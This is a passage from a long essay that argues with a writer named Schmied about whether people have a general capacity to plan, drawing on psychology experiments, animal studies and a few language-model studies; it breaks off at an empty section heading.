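More recent experiments suggest that people know themselves better than Nisbett and Wilson thought. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size or plot quality. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same thing from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between report and estimate was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice.

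People were less accurate about how they had chosen than about what they cared about. Only 40% weighed all the features fully, while the rest used shortcuts such as deciding by a single feature. People's reports of which shortcuts they had used were only modestly related to the researchers' estimates, with standardised coefficients between 0.22 and 0.27. Schmied's introspective claim is about how people choose, so these less accurate reports are the ones relevant to it.

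Nick Chater, a professor of behavioural science, goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. In *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that there are no hidden beliefs or desires for introspection to find. Readers can immediately explain why Anna Karenina acted as she did, although she has no inner life beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks people explain themselves the same way, inventing reasons as they go. The brain keeps these inventions coherent by fitting each one to earlier thoughts and actions, much as a judge decides a new case by looking at previous ones.

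This supports Schmied's view that people tell stories about goals to explain behaviour that no lasting goal produced. But Schmied's own explanation depends on people wanting to seem diligent or clever, which is impossible if nobody has desires. Tristan Bekinschtein (2018), who reviewed the book, liked the idea of constant improvisation but resisted the claim that people have no desires, motives or fears. Even an improviser could carry out a long plan by acting consistently with earlier choices. For example, someone who agreed on Monday to visit a friend could buy the train ticket on Thursday.

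### Is the social explanation simpler?

Schmied argues that his hypothesis is simpler because it doesn't include a separate planning process. But it needs a large store of routines, a way to pick the right one for the occasion, and a desire to be a certain sort of person. If the brain can already look a few steps ahead in a kitchen, using that ability to think about next year might require less new machinery than a separate set of social routines.

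He also expects that the first agent to arise naturally would have become one "in the stupidest, most hacky way possible". This is reasonable to expect of evolution, but it doesn't support copying in particular, because extending an ability the brain already has is also a crude hack.

### The visa application

The commenter who had planned a UK visa application asked how Schmied's theory explained the planning. Schmied answered that "I need a visa" began as words the commenter had heard somewhere and that their brain kept for a social reason, though it may look like a fact they simply remembered. By contrast, Schmied said he couldn't recall the name of the Congo's capital, despite hearing it often, because knowing it had nothing to do with his idea of being a cool and responsible person.

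The supposed social reason baffled the commenter, who said it seemed like an epicycle, the same charge Schmied makes against the planning view. The commenter also knew that the capitals of the two Congos are Kinshasa and Brazzaville, though not which is which, and asked why that had stuck. Another reader answered on Schmied's behalf that his theory is about where desires come from, so the commenter must have had some desire that Schmied lacked. Schmied agreed, but wouldn't go so far as to claim that all such desires are social.

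The answer makes the commenter's charge more convincing. If remembering a fact shows that someone had a social reason to learn it, and forgetting it shows that they had none, the theory fits any pattern of memory. To test it, researchers would have to measure the social reason separately from memory. They could ask people what kinds of knowledge would make them look competent, give them new facts of various kinds, and check weeks later which ones they remembered.

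Even if that test supported Schmied, it would only explain how the commenter came to have certain facts and motives. Learning facts from others doesn't show that someone also learned from others how to combine them. Suppose a friend tells you that her wedding starts at noon and that the train takes three hours, so you catch the nine o'clock train. She gave you both facts, but she didn't teach you to subtract. You probably learned that from a teacher, but we know this from your schooling, not from what your friend told you.

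A parent or teacher may likewise have taught the commenter to work back from travel dates to a graduation date, and Schmied may be right that most people who plan backwards learned it that way. But he needs separate evidence for this, and pointing out where the commenter heard about visas doesn't provide it.

### What would count against Schmied's view

Schmied describes abstract frames like his as important but "usually not strictly falsifiable". But some results would count heavily against his frame. Researchers could test the frame by giving adults an unfamiliar goal whose result arrives weeks later, such as obtaining a permit in an invented country, and supplying all the rules in writing. Participants would work alone and anonymously, nobody would show them a method, and no everyday routine would fit the rules.

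Schmied already accepts that some people plan backwards, so a few successes wouldn't count against his view. But if most participants worked out a valid sequence of steps before acting, and corrected it as soon as one rule changed, they would have a general procedure for combining facts. If participants whom nobody had taught to plan backwards did about as well as the others, they probably didn't learn the procedure from other people. Schmied could still say that the successful planners were motivated by wanting to see themselves as clever, but this would only explain why they tried, not how they found the right steps. If most participants fell back on the nearest familiar routine and stuck to it after the rules changed, the result would favour Schmied.

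## Planning as a skill that a general learner acquires

One can accept much of Schmied's account of where planning comes from and still reject his conclusion. On a middle view, people start life with a general capacity to learn, and planning is one of the things they learn, partly from others and partly from practice.

The commenter who defended a small core of general-purpose behaviours, such as checking one's own reasoning, came close to this view by granting that school may have taught people even those. In *Social agency*, Schmied says that the most capable people have, at best, a habit of paying attention to small doubts, biases and known ways of going wrong. He regards this self-checking not as a core of agency but as one more pattern in a person's collection, which operates when something in the situation activates it.

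The factual question behind this difference is whether people learn only a routine, checking their reasoning where a teacher once told them to, or a more general skill. Someone with the general skill starts checking in an unfamiliar task, and checks most carefully where mistakes matter most. The middle view needs an account of how a learner could acquire that skill.

### Cognitive gadgets

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people pass on more through culture than the beliefs, skills and tools that interest most writers on cultural evolution. She thinks they also pass on the mental processes that work on this material. She calls these processes cognitive gadgets, and her main examples include imitation, language and mindreading, which means working out what other people think and feel.

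Reading is the clearest case of a learned ability that looks inborn. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, so humans can't have evolved genes for reading. Yet literate adults have brain machinery dedicated to it, which develops during childhood from parts that evolved for other purposes. Heyes thinks many abilities that look inborn develop in much the same way.

The learner still needs something to start with, and Heyes describes a genetic "starter kit" that is very similar to a chimpanzee's, with some small but important changes. Humans are more tolerant of each other than chimpanzees are and care more about social rewards. Newborns look longer at face-like patterns and suck harder on a dummy to hear speech. Humans also have a larger capacity for associative learning, which is learning which events go together and which actions bring rewards. Their executive functions are stronger too,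 so they are better at holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. These traits make children good at learning from adults, but none of them is a program for a particular skill.

Heyes's account of imitation shows how a gadget could be built. A boy who copies men walking with their hands behind their backs can't see his own hands, so it isn't obvious how he knows his posture matches theirs. Heyes thinks he has learned links between how a movement looks and how it feels, from watching himself, looking in mirrors and being around adults who copied him. Adults don't normally imitate robots, but after a short training session that paired a robot's movements with their own, they imitated it as much as they imitated people. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, also think faithful imitation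 needs very little built-in machinery and can come from ordinary trial and error.

For mindreading, Heyes relies on a natural experiment in Nicaragua. The first deaf people to learn the country's new sign language did so when it had few words for mental states. People who learned it about ten years later had more of these words and were better at recognising that someone else held a false belief. The first group had had ten more years to observe people and reflect on their own minds, so those activities evidently couldn't replace conversation.

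Heyes's case studies do not include planning, but she suggests that researchers study causal understanding and memory for particular past events next, and a planner would use both. Her later work on how people judge their own thinking comes closer to the commenter's small core.

### Learning to judge one's own thinking

Checking one's reasoning is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowing Ourselves Together* that people learn deliberate metacognition from their culture. They distinguish it from automatic monitoring, which makes a skilled typist slow down by a fraction of a second after hitting a wrong key. Reporting the mistake takes conscious attention and is harder when the typist has other things to think about.

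On one account, a child has to learn to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear, and then learn what it signifies. Adults can help with both. In peek-a-boo, a baby alternates between seeing a face and not seeing it, and hears a different phrase for each. Later, teachers preparing children for multiple-choice tests teach them to reread questions that look easy, in case they are traps. Trials in American and European schools found that children learned more from texts and in mathematics after teachers trained them to set goals and question themselves.

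Some of the laboratory evidence for cultural learning is weaker than it looks. People usually judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read. When experimenters made the false statements easy to read and the true ones hard, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Heyes and colleagues count this as cultural learning because an experimenter arranged the statements. But the participants learned from a pattern in what they read, and they could have learned the same thing if the pattern had arisen by chance.

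The school trials don't have this problem, but they show only that teaching improves metacognition, and children could already have some of it before they are taught. When three-year-olds can show how sure they are by pointing to pictures, they do better than chance at judging their own answers. They can't have learned this at school, but they may have learned it from parents asking them "Are you sure?"

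Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody had used twins to estimate how much genes affect the accuracy of people's confidence, or compared that accuracy across cultures. They also had no direct evidence on whether culture builds the mechanisms for evaluating thoughts or only teaches people to use them. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* proposes that the capacity to evaluate one's own thoughts probably spread through both genes and cultural learning. If so, the small core could be an inborn ability to notice that something is wrong, plus learned responses to that feeling.

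### Talking oneself through a task

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed that people learn to direct themselves by first talking with others. An adult tells a child what to do, the child starts giving herself instructions aloud, and eventually she gives them silently, as inner speech. Vygotsky thought that when young children talk to themselves while they play, the speech helps them direct their own actions. Jean Piaget, who had already noticed this behavior, took it for immature speech that fades as children learn to consider their listeners.

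To test this, Vygotsky and his colleagues made children's activities harder, for example by leaving out a pencil of the colour a child needed. The children's talk to themselves almost doubled. He also describes a boy whose pencil broke while he was drawing a tram. The boy muttered that it was broken, picked up some paints and drew a tram that had been in an accident. Small children say what a drawing is after they finish it, older ones say it partway through, and eventually they say it before they start.

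Vygotsky and Schmied agree that the words come from other people. But Schmied treats a sentence such as "if I order food, food will arrive" as a story that stands in for planning, while Vygotsky thinks children use such sentences to plan. Vygotsky's observations don't show whether the plan or the words come first. A child who announces that she is going to draw a tram may have formed the plan before she put it into words.

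### Objections to the gadget theory

In a commentary published with Heyes's précis, Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argued that she should have counted executive functions as gadgets too. They point out that rewarding people for switching between tasks makes them switch more readily, and that self-control practised in one setting often fails to appear in another. Heyes now finds their proposal plausible, although she wonders how wild animals could get enough social experience to develop such functions.

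Their proposal complicates the middle view. Planning requires keeping a goal in mind and resisting distractions, so if people learn these abilities too, less of the capacity to plan is inborn. But if each ability stays tied to the setting where a person learned it, the result looks more like Schmied's collection of separate habits than a general skill.

Ian Apperly questioned the comparison with reading because readers decode written signs, and nobody has found a similar code for reading minds. Someone who knows what a belief is still has to work out which of the many things they know about a colleague explains why she is late. Apperly thinks people learn to pick out the relevant facts through a long apprenticeship. Planning seems similar. A teacher can tell a student to work back from the deadline but can't list in advance every fact that will matter, so the student has to learn a great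 deal from experience.

Other critics doubt that anyone can separate the contributions of genes, individual experience and culture. Heyes replies that researchers can vary one and see what changes, as bakers can add more flour to find out what it does for a cake. She accepts that a culturally learned skill could become partly inborn if natural selection favoured children who picked it up with less help. She has looked for signs of this, such as faster learning in natural conditions than in unnatural ones, and found none. But she didn't examine planning, and if planning had become partly inborn in this way, it would be hard to tell an inborn planner from a learned one.

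A more practical difficulty is that every child grows up among adults who make plans, which makes it hard to test whether children learn planning from their culture. Byrnes raised the same problem when a reader suggested to him that babies learn from their culture that objects still exist when out of sight. He asked what evidence could show this, since no culture treats objects any other way. He also cited an experiment in which chicks behaved as if they had the idea without ever having met another animal. For planning, researchers could still compare children whose parents often talk about plans with children whose parents rarely do, as they have done for mindreading.

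### The cost of thinking

A person who learns to plan also has to learn when to stop. Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and their colleagues treat thinking as a kind of action that has a price. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) distinguishes physical actions, which move someone through the world, from computations, which change what they believe. A computation is worthwhile if it improves the choice by more than it costs:

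net value of thinking = expected value of the best option after thinking − expected value of the option that looks best now − cost of thinking

If no result of the thinking could change the choice, the first two terms are equal, and all that remains is the time and effort the thinking takes. For example, someone who has already decided to take the only train of the day gains nothing from comparing routes.

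To study planning, which they can't observe directly, the researchers use a computer task in which clicks stand in for steps of planning. A participant guides a spider through a branching maze and gains or loses points at each place it visits. These values are hidden at first, and clicking on a place reveals its value but deducts points from the score. The computer records which places the participant clicks on, in what order, and when they stop clicking and start moving the spider. The final score is the total from the places on the chosen path minus the points deducted for clicking.

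He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, designed a version that rewards an unusual way of planning. Only one branch begins with a gain. It ends in two places, one worth 50 points and the other worth −50, and the participant can't tell which is which without clicking. Inspecting a place at the end of a branch costs 30 points. Leaving aside the smaller values and fees along the way, a participant who has found the right branch faces these options:

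| End places inspected | Expected value at the end | Fees | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 60 | −10 |

One click is enough, because if the first place is worth −50, the other must be worth 50. If the fee were above 50 points, guessing would be better than clicking.

The formula above omits the value that one step of thinking can have by making later steps possible. For example, looking at the start of a branch uses only 1 point and reveals little about the end, but it shows the participant where the 30-point click is worthwhile. A perfect planner would have to consider every sequence of clicks, which can be harder than the original problem. People might judge each click only by its immediate benefit, but *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that nobody had tested that idea directly.

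### How planning changes with practice

He and Lieder gave 349 people 120 rounds of this task. Participants knew the largest and smallest possible rewards and the score the best strategy could achieve, but nobody showed them a strategy or told them the fees. The share of participants using the best strategy rose from 0.79% in the first round to 28.57% in the last.

This counts against the strongest form of Schmied's view, that people don't learn to plan mainly from feedback about how well their plans work. Some participants learned a new way of planning from their scores, with no one to imitate. But the scores arrived within seconds, and most participants never found the strategy. The average score rose by only about 0.01 points per round, or little more than one point over the whole session.

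He and Lieder then compared several explanations of how participants' clicks changed. In the most successful one, people learn from reward how to think. A participant starts with tendencies such as looking at nearby places first or stopping once a path seems good enough. When a round goes well, the tendencies behind its clicks become stronger. The creature of habit at the fork learned which way to turn in a similar way, but here the learner is choosing what to think about. An ordinary learning process could therefore improve planning without a separate planning faculty.

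That explanation fitted about 61% of participants best. For another 39%, the best explanation was that they repeated the clicks they had made most often, regardless of the results, so even planning can apparently become a habit. The idea that people choose from a fixed set of strategies they already know fitted almost nobody.

The winning model shows how someone could improve at planning, but not how a person who had never planned could begin. He and Lieder gave it 63 features to learn about, and some of these, such as how uncertain a place's value is, are already part of planning. The model also learned the strategy more slowly than people did. Some participants may have noticed that one end was always good and the other bad, and reasoned from that about how to plan instead of learning from reward.

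People also adjust their planning to simpler conditions. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, reanalysed two experiments with 382 participants. In one, participants gradually learned to inspect distant places first when that worked best, and nearby places first when it didn't. In the other, they learned how much to plan as the costs and benefits of planning varied. Only 224 participants (about 59%) showed clear signs of learning in their task.

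*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) reports that even extensive practice didn't bring people close to the best strategy in another version of the task, and describes an attempt to help them with a written decision aid. This suggests why culture might matter so much even if individuals can learn to plan alone. A strategy that most people miss in 120 rounds can be explained in one sentence: find the branch that starts with a gain, then look at one of its ends.

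*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* reports that participants in similar experiments tended to reveal places in the order they would visit them, even when another order would have worked just as well. This tendency seems not to come from the task. It may be innate, or people may have learned it from years of moving through the world one step at a time. The task can't show which, because adults come to it with too much experience. The mazes were also small, and the result of every move was certain, whereas someone planning a career has to allow for events that make the later steps irrelevant.

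### Evidence from language models

Schmied thinks language models, which are trained to continue text, became agents much as he believes people do. They first imitated plans in human writing, and then developers reinforced their successful attempts. Another reader saw small models that can write code as a hint that a compact core exists, because such models have little room for separate heuristics.

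In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied four general procedures in language models: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, rewarding correct answers. Qwen, which already checked and backtracked more before this training, improved much more. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these procedures before the reward training, it caught up with Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. A model can therefore learn a general method by copying examples and then get better at using it through reward, as people do according to the middle view.

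It is less clear whether reward also creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. But when each model could make many attempts, the versions without this training solved more problems. Reward seemed to make existing methods more reliable without adding new ones. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in any attempt.

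In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it wrote rhyming couplets, and found that it chose a final word for the second line and then wrote the line to lead to it. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible final words, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

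Training on human text can produce a language model that looks ahead, so people may also acquire a real ability to plan, even if they learn it by imitation. But a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while children learn from much less language and from acting in the world, so they may learn to plan in a different way.

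## Whether people look ahead when they choose

Researchers have tested whether people, rats and ravens look ahead when they choose, and the competing views of human agency predict different results.

If humans have a general planning capacity, they should adjust at once to a new task without being shown how, and fail mainly when it has more steps than they can keep in mind. If planning is a skill that a general learner acquires, people should look further ahead with practice and do better after someone explains how the task works. Schmied's expectations are harder to state. He grants that people have flexible heuristics for their immediate surroundings, so he can accept good results on a task that takes seconds. He would have more trouble explaining people who search many steps ahead through an unfamiliar problem, or animals that have almost no culture and still prepare for the next day.

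### Making a reward worthless

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats sick. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less by tasting them again. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. They behaved like the planner in the example of the fork with the apple and the bread.

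After much longer training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Researchers define a habit by this persistence, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

People pass the same test after moderate training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which participants learned two actions that each earned a different food, then ate one food until they wanted no more of it. They then chose the action for that food less often, again without receiving any food during the test.

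In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published what was for years the only experiment to show that long training makes human actions insensitive to their outcomes. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips, 16 for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate their fill of one snack. The three-day group cut back less on pressing the key for that snack than the one-day group did.

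De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through long training, with about 300 people, and failed every time. In one attempt, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes in plain view. People who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than people who had practised twice. Two other attempts followed Tricomi's procedure closely. In the larger one, people trained for three days averaged 8,642 presses during training and people trained for one day averaged 1,897, yet both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar degree. The data were about four times as likely if the extra training made no difference as if it did.

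This failure supports the case for a general planning capacity, because people could still stop pressing when they had eaten enough, even after thousands of repetitions. But the test measures only the balance between habit and planning. Someone who stops pressing may have no habit, or may have one and override it. Participants also made some presses for outcomes they no longer wanted, so the result doesn't show that people form few habits.

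The failure counts against Schmied because it makes it doubtful that repetition alone explains why adults rely on routines. He could reply that three days is too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. He could also reply that, in both repeats of Tricomi's experiment, the experimenters told participants every day that they needn't keep pressing if they wanted no more of the snacks, so people may have stopped because they had been given permission. But they still had to know which key earned which snack to stop pressing the right one.

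More recent experiments have had some success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that longer training with a mobile phone game made people less sensitive to a reward losing its value. However, the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They had not yet compared these responses with people's habits in ordinary life.

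Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters may also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't reduce the value of the outcome enough. For example, a participant who still wants a few M&Ms may press the key to get them rather than out of habit.

### A choice in two steps

Pressing a key for a snack takes one step. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to test whether people can look two steps ahead (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*).

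A participant first chooses between two Tibetan characters, A and B. Character A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink one 30%, and B has the opposite chances. Each screen offers two more options, and each option pays money with its own probability. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning which option is best. The experimenters tell participants that each character leads mainly to one screen, but not which one.

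Someone who uses a world model can value a character by asking where it leads and what they could get there:

value of a character = 0.7 × value of the best option on its usual screen + 0.3 × value of the best option on the other screen

Suppose all four options start with a value of 0.5. A participant chooses A, lands on the pink screen by a rare transition, picks an option and wins a coin worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of that option rises to 0.75. The planner then values the two characters as follows:

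- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead to the pink screen. A person who only repeats rewarded choices would credit A, raising its stored value from 0.5 to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, and would choose A again. The two strategies lead to different choices only after rare transitions.

| Last round | Without planning | With planning |
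|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, coin | Repeat the character | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, coin | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no coin | Switch | Repeat |

These are tendencies, since a single disappointment needn't outweigh a long record of wins.

A person can also do some of each. Daw and colleagues allowed for this by giving every participant a planning weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

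combined value = *w* × value from planning + (1 − *w*) × value from past reward

In the example, the participant switches to B only if *w* is above about 0.71.

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and their choices showed both patterns. They tended to choose the same character again after winning a coin, but this tendency was much weaker when the coin had followed a rare transition. The median planning weight was 0.39, so a typical participant would have chosen A again in the example, with some inclination towards B.

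Brain scans from the same experiment are evidence against treating planning and reward learning as separate systems. Researchers had associated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with simple learning from reward. But its activity reflected both values learned from reward and values calculated by planning, and the planning values had more influence in people who planned more in the game. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the simpler reward-learning system, which could then repeat the planned choices without working them out again. Some habits could therefore begin as plans, and they would look just like routines copied from other people.

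### What people think the game is

The weight of 0.39 may reflect the instructions more than the participants. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare used a version of the game to study habits, but their results fitted neither planning nor learning from reward. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report concluding that people had misunderstood the rules. They kept the probabilities the same but rewrote the instructions as a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained why a journey sometimes ended in the wrong place.

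The story made a large difference. On a poster about the experiments, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported a median planning weight of 0.76 among 21 people who heard the carpet story and 0.79 among 24 who heard the spaceship story. The median was 0.27 in an earlier experiment, in which 206 people got the usual abstract instructions. The published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), argues that people mostly plan in this game and that simple reward learning has little influence, if any. But not everyone became a planner, as a quarter of the carpet group had weights below 0.56 and a quarter of the spaceship group below 0.51.

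Feher da Silva and Hare also showed that the standard analysis can misclassify planners. They simulated players who always planned but wrongly believed that one of the characters was unlucky, and so halved the value of whatever came after it. The analysis classified these players as part planner and part reward learner. It might misclassify a real participant with a similar superstition in the same way.

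But confusion about the rules is only part of the explanation. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment and found that better instructions increase planning, but people are still more likely to choose the same character again after getting a coin. Leaving out the few participants who failed questions about the rules made no real difference. The coin's effect was stronger when each option stayed in one place on the screen, so that people could choose it with the same movement every time.

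A larger set of experiments supports Luna and colleagues. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues told participants that an option's colour affected their chance of a reward and that its position on the screen did not. Everyone had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before starting. Participants were still about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a reward, even when the next round offered two different colours. This bias cost them money, but three days of practice didn't eliminate it. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same bias when they reanalysed data from Feher da Silva and Hare's story experiments. It was stronger in people with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

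So people do look two steps ahead when they understand the situation, but rewards also affect their choices in ways they know to be irrelevant. Both findings are compatible with general planning, which doesn't require people to rely on planning alone. The effect of the story is more interesting, because Schmied holds that people imagine the future with a model made of stories instead of a model of the physical world. In these experiments, the model was a story about flying carpets. People had just heard it from a stranger, and they combined this borrowed knowledge with real planning to work out choices that nobody had shown them.

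However, a player could get the planner's score with a simpler method that isn't planning in the strict sense. After winning a coin on the pink screen, they could follow the heuristic "choose the character that usually leads to pink", without assigning a value to anything. But nobody gave participants this rule, and to invent it they would have had to understand how the characters and screens were connected.

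### How well the two tests agree

If devaluation tests and the two-step game both measure planning, the same people should do well on both, but the evidence is mixed. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) found that people who planned more in the two-step game adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. How much they learned from simple reward was unrelated to how well they adjusted. But in the phone experiment, planning in the two-step game predicted neither habits nor goal-directed behaviour, and people who learned more from simple reward were more goal-directed. That last analysis was exploratory, so its result could easily be due to chance.

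People's scores also depend on the version of the task. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, found that people plan more after practising in settings where planning improves their results. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no sign of planning on a two-step task, even among healthy participants, but found clear differences in planning when people played a board game. A low score on the two-step task is therefore poor evidence that someone can't plan.

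### How far ahead people look

Two steps are few enough to consider every possibility. Schmied's argument about computation concerns longer plans, where the possibilities multiply, and it doesn't establish how well an approximation that takes little computation can do.

Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai trees in your head*, studied one kind of approximation. Participants moved between six boxes, each with two exits, and won or lost a fixed amount of money on every move. They had to plan up to eight moves in advance, which meant up to 256 possible routes. Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop considering a route as soon as they reached a large loss.

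Pruning a route at a large loss saves effort, but it can be a mistake. If one route loses 70 and then wins 140, and another loses 20 and then wins 20, the first is worth 70 in total and the second nothing. Someone who stops considering the first route at the loss of 70 never takes the 140 into account. Participants kept pruning this way even when it cost them money, so it seems to have been more of a reflex than a calculated way to save effort.

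In a later study of the same kind of task, Huys and colleagues (2015) found that people also divided long sequences into shorter ones and solved these separately. With practice, individual participants came to favour particular short sequences, which differed from person to person, and reused them as units. Nobody had shown them these routines, so people can build up a stock of habits while solving a problem alone, whereas Schmied attributes such habits mostly to copying.

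Planning also gets deeper with experience. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. It is harder than noughts and crosses but easier to analyse than chess. The researchers built a computer model of a player, which works roughly as follows:

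1. It scores a position by features such as three pieces in a row with a gap for the fourth, and sometimes overlooks one.
2. It picks the most promising line of play, imagines the next moves and scores the new positions.
3. It drops moves that look much worse than the best one.
4. It repeats this for a while, then makes the move that leads to the best position it has found.

Van Opheusden and colleagues adjusted the model to best predict each person's moves, then measured how many moves ahead it searched. More experienced players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones. They also overlooked fewer features of the board.

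This is stronger evidence of search than the two-step game provides, because a board game produces positions that neither player has seen before, so memorised responses wouldn't help much. But the estimated depth of search depends on the model being roughly right, and a player who learned to recognise subtler patterns might seem to be looking further ahead than they were. The improvement also fits the view that planning is partly a learned skill better than the view that people have a fixed planner that only needs facts, though experience may have improved only their play at this game.

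Damage to one part of the brain can impair planning in the same game. *Disentangling the Component Processes* compared people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, with healthy people and with patients whose damage was elsewhere. Patients with damage to this region searched less deeply and tended to overlook relevant information. This suggests that planning depends on particular brain machinery, but that machinery isn't necessarily inborn, since literate adults also have brain machinery for reading, which is learned.

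### Planning with a simpler picture

Another way to make planning easier is to leave some details out of the plan from the start. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) asked people to navigate mazes on a screen and then tested which obstacles they had been aware of. People noticed and remembered the obstacles that mattered to their route better than the others.

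Ho and colleagues explain this as a bargain between the quality of a plan and the effort of keeping things in mind:

value of a simplified picture = value of the plan it leads to − cost of the details it includes

Suppose that a planner loses 1 point for each obstacle they keep in mind. If they forgot a wall across the direct route, they would lose 4 points to a detour, so that wall is worth including. Including a wall in a corner that no sensible route passes through would lose them 1 point and save nothing, so a good planner ignores it.

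People can't easily know which walls to ignore before they have planned a route. Comparing every possible simplification would take more work than planning with the full maze. The formula describes which simplified picture of the maze people end up with, but not how they find it. In a maze, they can perhaps tell which walls matter by glancing along the obvious path. Someone who wants to emigrate can't do this, because they don't yet know which of the many regulations apply to them.

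Other people may help most by reducing a problem to a few steps. A friend does this by saying "you need a job offer first, then the visa." An aspiring doctor gets similar help from the normal sequence of school, medical school and hospital training. Anyone can think through so few steps, so Schmied's objection that the wider world is too complicated to plan through is much weaker here. He would still be right that most people could not have worked out the steps for themselves.

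### Ravens and rats

Animals with little or no culture can't have learned to plan from stories, so they offer a different kind of test. For *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens, birds that don't use tools in the wild, to get food out of a box with a particular stone. They took the box away, later offered the ravens a tray with the stone and several useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes after that. The ravens usually picked the stone, kept it and used it when the box returned, even when the delay was 17 hours. They did about as well with a bottle cap that they could trade for food. They also often chose the stone over a small piece of food that they could have eaten immediately.

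Johan Lind (2018) challenged this interpretation in *What can associative learning do for planning?*. During training, the stone had regularly come just before food, and things that come before food become rewarding in themselves. A raven could therefore choose the stone because it had become the most attractive object on the tray. When the box returned, the sight of it would trigger the response that had worked before. The raven wouldn't have to imagine the future, so the 17-hour delay would make no difference. Lind simulated animals that learned this way and had no world model, and their choices resembled those of the ravens and of great apes in similar experiments.

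The simulation shows that the ravens could have behaved as they did without planning, but it doesn't rule out that they planned. A devaluation test could help decide. Experimenters could let a raven eat its fill of the food in the box, then offer it the tray. A raven that plans should lose interest in the stone at once, while one that simply likes the stone should still take it. Experimenters could also let the raven watch someone destroy the box.

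Lind's explanation might also apply to people. A student who has learned to love good marks can work hard for years and end up with a career without having thought much about it. This is close to Schmied's view that immediate rewards can support behaviour whose real benefits come much later, although the ravens' reward was food and the student's is mostly approval.

Adams and Dickinson's rats are better evidence than the ravens, although pressing a lever is less impressive than saving a tool overnight. The rats pressed the lever less after the pellets lost their value, which a lasting attraction to the lever doesn't explain. So goal-directed action doesn't depend on culture when it takes only one step. Researchers still dispute whether an animal without culture can string many such steps together, which is the question that matters for Schmied's claim.

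### From minutes to years

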